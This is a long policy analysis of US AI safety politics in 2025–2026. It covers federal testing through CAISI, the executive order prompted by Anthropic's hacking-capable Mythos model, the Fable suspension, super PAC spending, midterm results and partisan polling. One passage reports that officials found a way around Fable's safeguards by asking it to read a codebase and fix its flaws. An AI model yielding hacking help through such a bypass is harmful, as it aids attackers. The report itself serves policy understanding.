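The 2025 reversal is the best test so far of whether safety conditions in government purchasing last. The first three rows of the table list rules about how agencies use AI, but these rules also affect what agencies need from suppliers.

| Condition | Origin | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies list the AI they use | Trump's 2020 order | Biden and Trump both kept it |
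| Human oversight and a way to appeal | Biden's OMB, 2024 | Trump's OMB kept both in April 2025 |
| Telling people about AI use and letting them opt out | Biden's OMB, 2024 | Trump's OMB removed both in April 2025 |
| Biden's memo on planning for AI risks when buying | Biden's OMB, 2024 | Trump's OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Anthropic's terms | The Defense Department demanded their removal from late 2025 |
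| "Unbiased AI" terms | Trump's 2025 order | No change of administration yet |

The conditions that lasted mostly help agencies keep track of their own systems, which any president may find useful. None of the conditions in the table required a developer to reduce catastrophic risks, so there is no direct evidence on whether such a condition would have lasted.

The safety terms most likely to last are probably those a later buyer would want anyway, such as good cybersecurity, independent testing and advance notice of model changes. These would reduce some serious risks. Contract terms that limit the government's own use of AI are much less likely to last, because the government can refuse to sign another contract that includes them.

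## Arguing for safety as national security

The main reason to argue for AI safety as national security is that a policy is more likely to last if the next president would want it anyway. Hardly anyone in either party disputes that the federal government should protect the country from hacking and biological weapons, so even a president who dislikes regulation has reason to test AI models that might help with either. Security agencies also outlast presidents. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks, has existed since 1952, while most of the AI specialists Biden hired were gone within three months of his leaving office.

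Some advocates adopted the language of national security soon after the 2025 reversal. In a favorable post about Trump's AI Action Plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that developers often can't explain why their models produce a given output, and called this a "serious national security risk." The group could just as well have described it as a scientific or consumer problem, but a Republican White House was more likely to listen to an argument about security.

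### CAISI after its renaming

The best evidence that the approach works is that federal testing of AI models survived a change of party and grew under the president who revoked Biden's order. The AI Safety Institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After Lutnick renamed it CAISI, the center kept both agreements but renegotiated them to fit his instructions and the Action Plan. In May 2026 it added three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it would evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

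The White House's July 2025 Action Plan gave this work political backing. It warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a response from IAPS, a think tank concerned with AI risks, praised the plan for having CAISI lead national security evaluations of frontier models.

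But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so their survival is weak evidence of whether a binding requirement would have lasted. The program also had to narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick said the center would focus on "demonstrable risks". That focus favors dangers that officials already understand, and persuading people to take loss of control seriously was harder in 2025.

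### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and first gave it to a limited group of companies. Some, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that major companies with early access also warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

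The White House took about two months to settle on a response. In early May it floated vetting models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, then backed away within 48 hours, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of a draft order on AI. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

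He signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to others, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final order allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three steps:

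1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

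Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so news reports were wrong when they described it, as they often did, as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) called the plan "more or less" the same as Biden's. The two orders have similar aims, but they differ a good deal on paper:

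| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in its definition of a covered model | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control | Hacking |
| What developers had to do | Report their training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing |
| How it identified models | More than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | A classified threshold for hacking ability |
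| Government access before release | Not required; the AI Safety Institute made separate voluntary agreements | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Who can revoke it | Any later president | Any later president |

The White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

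### The withdrawal of Fable and the launch of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully by directing Anthropic, under export-control law, to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

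In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence against its account. Officials with a good case should be able to tell a company what is wrong with its product.

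The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lutnick said that in exchange the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Rinehart (2026) concluded in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that the department had "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols.

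OpenAI was affected too. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

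OpenAI could formally have refused, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, so the program was voluntary "in name only". Some people on the right agreed. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning technology think tank, said the order had really created an involuntary system of approval before release.

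The Center for American Progress also thinks the export controls contradicted the June order, which says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. The controls certainly contradicted the order's spirit, but legally the clause only governs how to read that section, and another part of the order expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore did not change whether the Commerce Department could block a model.

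### Whether capabilities matter more than advocacy

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argued that capable enough models create security risks no government can ignore, whoever is in charge. Opponents of regulation had a sympathetic president and direct access to him, but Trump still signed an order on testing after Anthropic's Mythos appeared. The newsletter saw this as vindicating what safety advocates had always predicted. But if the argument is right, Anthropic's development of Mythos did more to bring about the order than the advocates' lobbying did, whatever strategy they used.

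The timing supports this. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the administration's change of mind to Mythos. The model affected Congress too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had long dismissed AI risks, began urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk". Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the Great American AI Act, as Bullock noted.

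But "inevitable" is too strong. A Verge reporter cited in The Week's *AI*, a roundup of commentary, gave two other causes: other countries were writing their own AI rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised Trump against regulation, had lost his White House post in March. Trump still canceled the first signing more than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

The theory has more trouble explaining biology. OpenAI had warned about biological threats by mid-2025, yet Trump's order a year later covered only hacking. This is probably because companies could watch Mythos find flaws in their own software, while a biological danger may stay hypothetical until someone carries out an attack. If so, capabilities force governments to act mainly when the danger is easy to demonstrate, and advocates still have to argue for action on the other dangers.

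Transformer conceded much of this, noting that the order was voluntary, covered only cyber risk and didn't specify what would happen if a model proved too dangerous, and that Trump could easily change his mind. A later president could also revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided a framework for a workable system but should have made the system mandatory.

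Advocacy probably matters more for how well a government responds than for whether it responds. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the necessary experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS also quoted. His account fits with Green-Lowe's plan to have a bill drafted before a crisis. Having a good plan ready is worth more if crises are coming anyway.

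### Secrecy and discretion

Critics of the security framing object that it tends to give decisions to agencies that work in secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August 2026 but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). One of the groups behind the letter had used the security framing in 2025 and was now objecting to one of its results.

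Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes concentrated executive power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group wanted to know what the framework said, which companies took part and what legal authority it rested on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration had refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

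The refusal letter, dated 30 October, came with a list of the 30 withheld documents, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were apparently approving lists of customers five weeks before they finished the framework.

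Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the NSA's tests could help an attacker. Biden's reporting system also kept companies' answers confidential, but Biden published his threshold and the list of what companies had to report. The Trump administration could similarly publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can contest it, without revealing any test. The administration claimed that disclosing the framework or the messages about trusted partners could cause "grave damage to national security", which may be true of parts of them but is hard to believe of every page.

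Secret rules are also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagined a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that an administration could make approval depend on political concessions, including limits on what models can output. Neither showed that such abuse had happened. But the administration was already in a bitter contract dispute with Anthropic when it blocked the company's models, which gives people reason to wonder about its motives.

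The process could even make people less safe. Leicht and Phillips-Robins feared that a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in a new model might now hesitate to tell the government. Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities itself, and two months later it had to switch off its models.

Most of these critics think the government should have some power over AI. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute, and members of Congress have since introduced bills to create one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought the best place to start was voluntary reviews at CAISI, a civilian body with more AI expertise than most agencies. The June order mentions neither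 CAISI nor its agreements, and provides for consulting the Commerce Department only through the head of NIST.

### Neglected harms and the race with China

Arguing from national security also leaves out some of what Biden's order covered. Besides weapons, the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers, concerns that mostly don't fit easily into a security policy. The narrower approach doesn't stop anyone from pursuing those issues elsewhere, such as in state legislatures, but a coalition may be harder to hold together if one part of it gets the tests it wants and the others get nothing.

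The framing also leaves out some of the dangers that safety advocates care about most. The June order gives the government access before a developer shares a model with outsiders, so a company that uses a dangerous model only internally never has to offer it for testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned that some of the most serious future risks may come from this internal use. They also pointed out that a few weeks' warning can be enough to patch software but not to develop vaccines or stockpile protective equipment.

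Some evidence suggests that security-minded politicians can take a broader view. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country's loss of control could create an independent superintelligent actor. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. They raised these questions even though the committee focuses on China, but a year later Trump's order still omitted loss of control.

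The same focus can turn against safety, because anyone who sees AI as a contest with China has a reason to oppose whatever slows American companies. Trump gave this kind of reason when he canceled the May signing, and RANE warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models. One reply is that a model that helps foreign hackers break into American hospitals or banks is not much of a strategic advantage. Another is that testing can be quick. OpenAI waited only 12 days between its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval for a broad one, a delay unlikely to decide a race. Unpredictable rules may do more harm than a short delay, since a company can plan for a fixed 30-day review but not for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening.

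## Building support in both parties

Politicians seldom repeal policies they helped write. A senator who sponsored a testing program can claim credit for it and has staff who understand it, and a new president from the same party who wants to end it has to overrule an ally. Trump faced no such obstacle when he revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, because the order was Biden's alone. Many advocates concluded that a policy lasts only if the party that might later undo it helped make it.

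A policy can last without support from both parties, as the Affordable Care Act shows. But repealing that law would have taken health insurance away from millions of voters. Hardly any voters would notice the closure of an office that tests AI models, so it needs defenders in whichever party holds power.

### Allies on the right

One step was to have conservatives make the case to other conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, came from Republican politics. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads a second organization, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. In July 2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, started a $15 million project to win Republicans over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza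 Garcia, 2026).

In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about the danger of machines that nobody can control. That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden.

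Child safety could also help advocates win conservative support, because many conservatives who dislike regulating business make an exception for products that hurt children. In October 2025, a month after introducing their AI testing bill, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

These allies don't all want the same laws, though. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots gains little from a rule about reporting large training runs. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, warned after the 2026 elections that parents, local opponents of data centers and AI safety groups rarely talk to one another, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Uniting them against a bill has been easier than uniting them behind one. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, but no AI safety bill has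 come near that majority, and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill had not become law by December 2026.

### What each party's voters think

Two polls from September 2026 report opinion on AI by party. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15–16 September. It used web panels, which are usually less representative than randomly recruited ones.

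| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% |
| "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Answer: safety | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| The same question. Answer: innovation | *Trump and AI* | 10% | 18% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |
| Not sure about his handling of it | *Trump and AI* | 10% | 42% |

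The parties are further apart than answers to the safety question suggest. "Safety" could mean anything from deepfakes to human extinction, and few people will tell a pollster they oppose it. People are less likely to agree automatically with the question about speed, and the gap between the parties on that question is 22 points, compared with 7 on safety. Still, a majority of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, although their own president has resisted calls to slow it down.

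About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers on protecting workers, but they differed much more on environmental harm and on competing with other countries. Advocates who want Republican support therefore have good reason to talk about control and jobs, and to be careful about tying their cause to complaints about energy and water use.

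Neither party was clearly more trusted on AI that month. In the same poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said they could trust neither. In the online poll, 42% of Republicans had no view of Trump's AI policy, so many of them would probably go along with him if he signed a safety law, though they might equally accept a veto.

### A super PAC for each party

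Advocates also got involved in elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The first big one focused on AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First began opposing it a few months later, with money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

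The Leading the Future and Public First networks each run a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and Public First's Republican arm is Defending Our Values. The cryptocurrency industry used much the same model in 2024. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and political nonprofits before the 2026 elections.

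Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. But using that money for its other work lets the group put more of its remaining donations into campaigns. Republicans who already distrust Anthropic after its fight with the Defense Department may not see Public First as neutral.

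Separate arms let a network tailor its message to each party's voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another AI-funded ad calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these may win a network some gratitude from both candidates. But if voters never heard about AI, a new member of Congress can't claim that they elected him to regulate it or to leave it alone.

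### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026). Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts Public First's spending closer to $12 million and the total from pro-regulation groups above $18 million. Bores finished a close second among five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety.

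Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the safety side could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, replied that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". Carson was partly right. Leading the Future had picked Bores to scare other legislators away from AI bills, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate that way. Lasher, who beat Bores, also supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it wasn't crazy to argue that the group should have backed Bores.

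But the race, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, did nothing to build support in both parties. Pro-safety PACs had spent nearly $28 million on all their races by late June, according to a Transformer tally reported by Fortune (2026). If Politico's figure is right, almost two-thirds of that went into the Manhattan primary.

### The November elections

In November Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, starting in January 2027. By the election, AI super PACs had spent about $79 million across 68 congressional races, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

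Most of the money went into primaries or safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general election races had received only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First to lose, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These high win rates don't mean much, because many of the winners would have won without help.

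In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI-funded network lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. Leading the Future's two arms spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's own results, which White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists race by race, were mixed:

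- In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through a Republican primary. He then lost in November, although the district's new boundaries favored his party.
- In Nebraska it spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts in his Republican primary, and he kept his seat.
- In Colorado it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had campaigned for AI regulation.

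The losses aren't good evidence that voters reject Republicans who support AI safety. Newton blamed the party's defeat on high prices, the conflict with Iran, corruption and the administration's closeness to the technology industry. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, thought AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, but a person can vote against a data center because of electricity bills and have no opinion about AI escaping human control.

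The election made it harder to build Republican support. Fewer Republicans are left to recruit, and most of those who remain hold safer seats, where the primary is often the bigger threat. Public First's conservative arm may be more useful in those primaries than in November contests. In a close general election, helping a pro-safety candidate from either party annoys the other party.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. In Kansas, a conservative group responded with a pro-AI ad that warned of regulation by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Husted and Marshall both lost. Advocates want other Republicans to conclude that opposing AI rules is politically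 dangerous, but ads from a Democratic PAC make it rather easy to conclude that AI safety is a source of money for Republicans' opponents.

### Whether joint bills are weaker bills

Some allies of the safety movement think it concedes too much to win Republican support. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. Its three-year block on state rules for developing AI models drew most of the criticism. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, as saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The heads of two labor unions gave it a "hard no".

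This objection is partly right. The block on state laws was a concession to people who wanted less regulation, and a weak law that both parties support may last and still be nearly worthless. But the block wasn't simply a way to win Republican votes, because some conservatives disliked it too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preempting state laws a "non-starter".

Defenders of joint bills can reply that a strong bill without the votes to pass protects nobody. They can also now cite the SAFE AI Act, which would, among other measures, place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the strongest of the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December, and the only bipartisan one. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

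The SAFE AI Act is a less helpful example than it looks because it has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. A bill can stay strong while it needs one friendly Republican, but it will face more pressure to weaken when it needs several senators. Trahan's FRONTIER Act gives some reason to worry about this. Her revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the July version she wrote with Obernolte. He has not formally joined the revised bill, though she says they are still talking. She also revised it after the Democrats' victory, so his absence may not explain the change.

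### The prospects for a law in 2027

The day after the election, Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state law.

His argument starts with the size of the majority he thought Democrats might win, 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. That would leave them four votes short of the 60 they usually need in the Senate, but he expected Republicans to be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat. He also thought members of Congress would be less afraid of Leading the Future.

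*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Senate gains that would give Democrats 54 seats, counting the independents who caucus with them. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need in each case if every Democrat supported it.

| | 54 Democratic senators | 56 Democratic senators |
|---|---|---|
| To reach a final vote (60) | 6 | 4 |
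| To override a veto (67) | 13 | 11 |

An override would also take 290 votes in the House, so even on Hashim's highest figure, at least 29 Republicans would have to vote for it. In practice, Trump has to sign the bill, or at least not veto it.

Hashim thought Trump might, because he hates losing and could replace the advisers who advised him badly. AI companies are also likely to oppose regulation less, since they don't want to anger the new Congress. The administration has already moved some way, and its task force on advanced AI told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim added that nothing is certain with Trump.

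Some Republicans in Congress are interested too. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the FRONTIER Act has been pending, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In December Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research in 2025, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

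Others are more doubtful. Newton pointed out that the majority can't stop a filibuster or override a veto, and that nobody agrees on what "safe" AI means. He compared the moment to the years after 2016, when Congress argued about social media but never passed meaningful regulation. Franzen saw "no single Democratic AI mandate" in victories by very different candidates. Democrats with a large majority may also spend months fighting over whose bill to pass, and some will want it to include data center limits or strict liability. Trump already has a safety accord with the AI companies, signed in September, and may see no need for a law.

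A federal law in 2027 looks much more likely than it did before the election. Expecting one in the first few months seems optimistic, because Congress has to choose among three quite different bills and find at least four Republican senators, and then a president who opposes slowing AI down has to accept the result. Oversight will probably come sooner, since the president can't veto hearings. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect inquiries early in the new Congress.

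A law that passed with only four or six Republican votes would still be hard to repeal. But a later Republican majority could cut funding for an office the law created if it saw that office as a Democratic project. Advocates therefore have reason to seek more Republican sponsors than the bill needs to pass, even if that means waiting a few weeks or giving up a lesser provision. It would be a bad trade if the extra sponsors wanted to remove the power to stop a dangerous model.

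## Did the 2023 order provoke the backlash that undid it?

Knowing why so many Republicans opposed the 2023 order would help advocates who want Republican sponsors. If the order itself put Republicans off AI safety, as Green-Lowe suspected, advocates should be wary of acting through a president again. But if Trump would have revoked anything Biden had signed, advocates could have done little to prevent the revocation.

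People often run together three explanations that predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The order turned Republicans against AI safety | Republican support for AI rules falls after October 2023, and politicians who had been open to rules start opposing them |
| The order gave existing opponents a target | The main critics already opposed AI rules, attack particular parts of the order, and go on fighting AI rules after Trump revokes it |
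| Trump revoked the order because it was Biden's | Trump revokes Biden's orders whatever they contain, but accepts similar policies under his own name |

All three could be partly true.

### Whether Republicans changed their minds

Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, gave an early version of the first explanation. When Biden signed the order, Yglesias suggested that it was probably unwise to give the administration's AI safety work much coverage, because a high profile would "induce Republicans to oppose it". His warning was about attention, so it applies as much to a well-publicized bill as to an executive order.

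Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, later said much the same had happened. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he complained that the order had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law.

Whether the order provoked a backlash is easiest to check among voters, who were polled before and after it. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and Governing reported polls from the summer before the order, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA AI Polling Report 10.9.23* (2023) covers that September. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* followed in November. Later results come from TIME, *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government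 Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

| Date | View | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 78% | 75% | The Hill |
| August 2023 | Government regulation of AI will go too far | 39% | About 25% | Governing |
| September 2023 | A federal agency should regulate AI | 54% | 76% | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator |
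| November 2023 | The government should develop standards for testing that AI is safe | Over 70% | Over 70% | Ipsos |
| June 2024 | A careful approach is better than moving as fast as possible | 75% | 75% | TIME |
| July 2024 | The government should repeal the order | 43% | About 23% | *What voters want on AI from Trump* |
| August 2025 | AI that makes important decisions should have to pass a government test before use | 84% | 81% | Program for Public Consultation |
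| June 2026 | The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram |

The questions differ too much to show a precise trend, and the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned at least three of these polls. Its survey just after the signing, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, put Republican support for the order at 64%, though few respondents can have known much about the contents. Still, the polls show no collapse in Republican support for AI safety, and a collapse should be visible even in data this rough. The Maryland researchers at the Program for Public Consultation asked their question about government tests twice, and overall support was 81% in March 2024 and 79% in August 2025.

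The parties also differed on regulation before the order. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers consistently supported regulation less than Democrats did. But the gap seemed to be narrowing, because by 2023 most of the Republicans supported it too.

Republicans did become less worried about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%. The order might have contributed, but the timing in another dataset suggests the election was the cause. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 Americans a day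 since April 2024 whether they support developing AI further. Average Republican support moved above Democratic support only in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the White House and Congress. The monthly samples are small, and the survey began too late to catch the first reaction to the order. But an order signed in October 2023 is unlikely to have caused a shift 14 months later.

Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology may depend on whether their own party is in power. Pew Research Center polling on confidence in regulators fits that idea. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were the more skeptical party (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). Some of what looked like Republican hostility to AI regulation in 2024 was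 probably distrust of the Biden administration.

It makes more sense to look for a backlash among politicians, because they or their staff had read the order. Some of them opposed AI rules before Biden signed it. In July 2023, Ted Cruz rejected any version of the AI effort led by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Cruz thought Congress knew so little about AI that it would probably do harm, according to *Cruz shoots down Schumer effort to regulate AI* (2023). A month before the order, he also objected to requiring developers to get approval in advance, according to Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023).

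Other Republicans had more mixed views. Five weeks after Biden signed the order, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, described it fairly favorably. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), she noted that it mostly dealt with specific high-risk uses "as opposed to regulating the technology itself", and she supported its plans to recruit AI experts. A week later, Axios (2023) reported sharper complaints from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She thought the reporting requirement "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, then at the Commerce Department, answered that it was only an "information gathering exercise". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told reporters that Republicans were concerned about the use of the Defense Production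 Act. He granted that Biden had the right intentions but wanted to "do this with legislation".

By March 2024 Mace had become more critical of the order. Her next hearing was titled "White House Overreach on AI". In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she warned that making developers hand over their plans and data could scare away innovators. She quoted a letter from the attorneys general of twenty states, who thought the reporting requirement "lacks legal authority". She still welcomed the order's hiring provisions.

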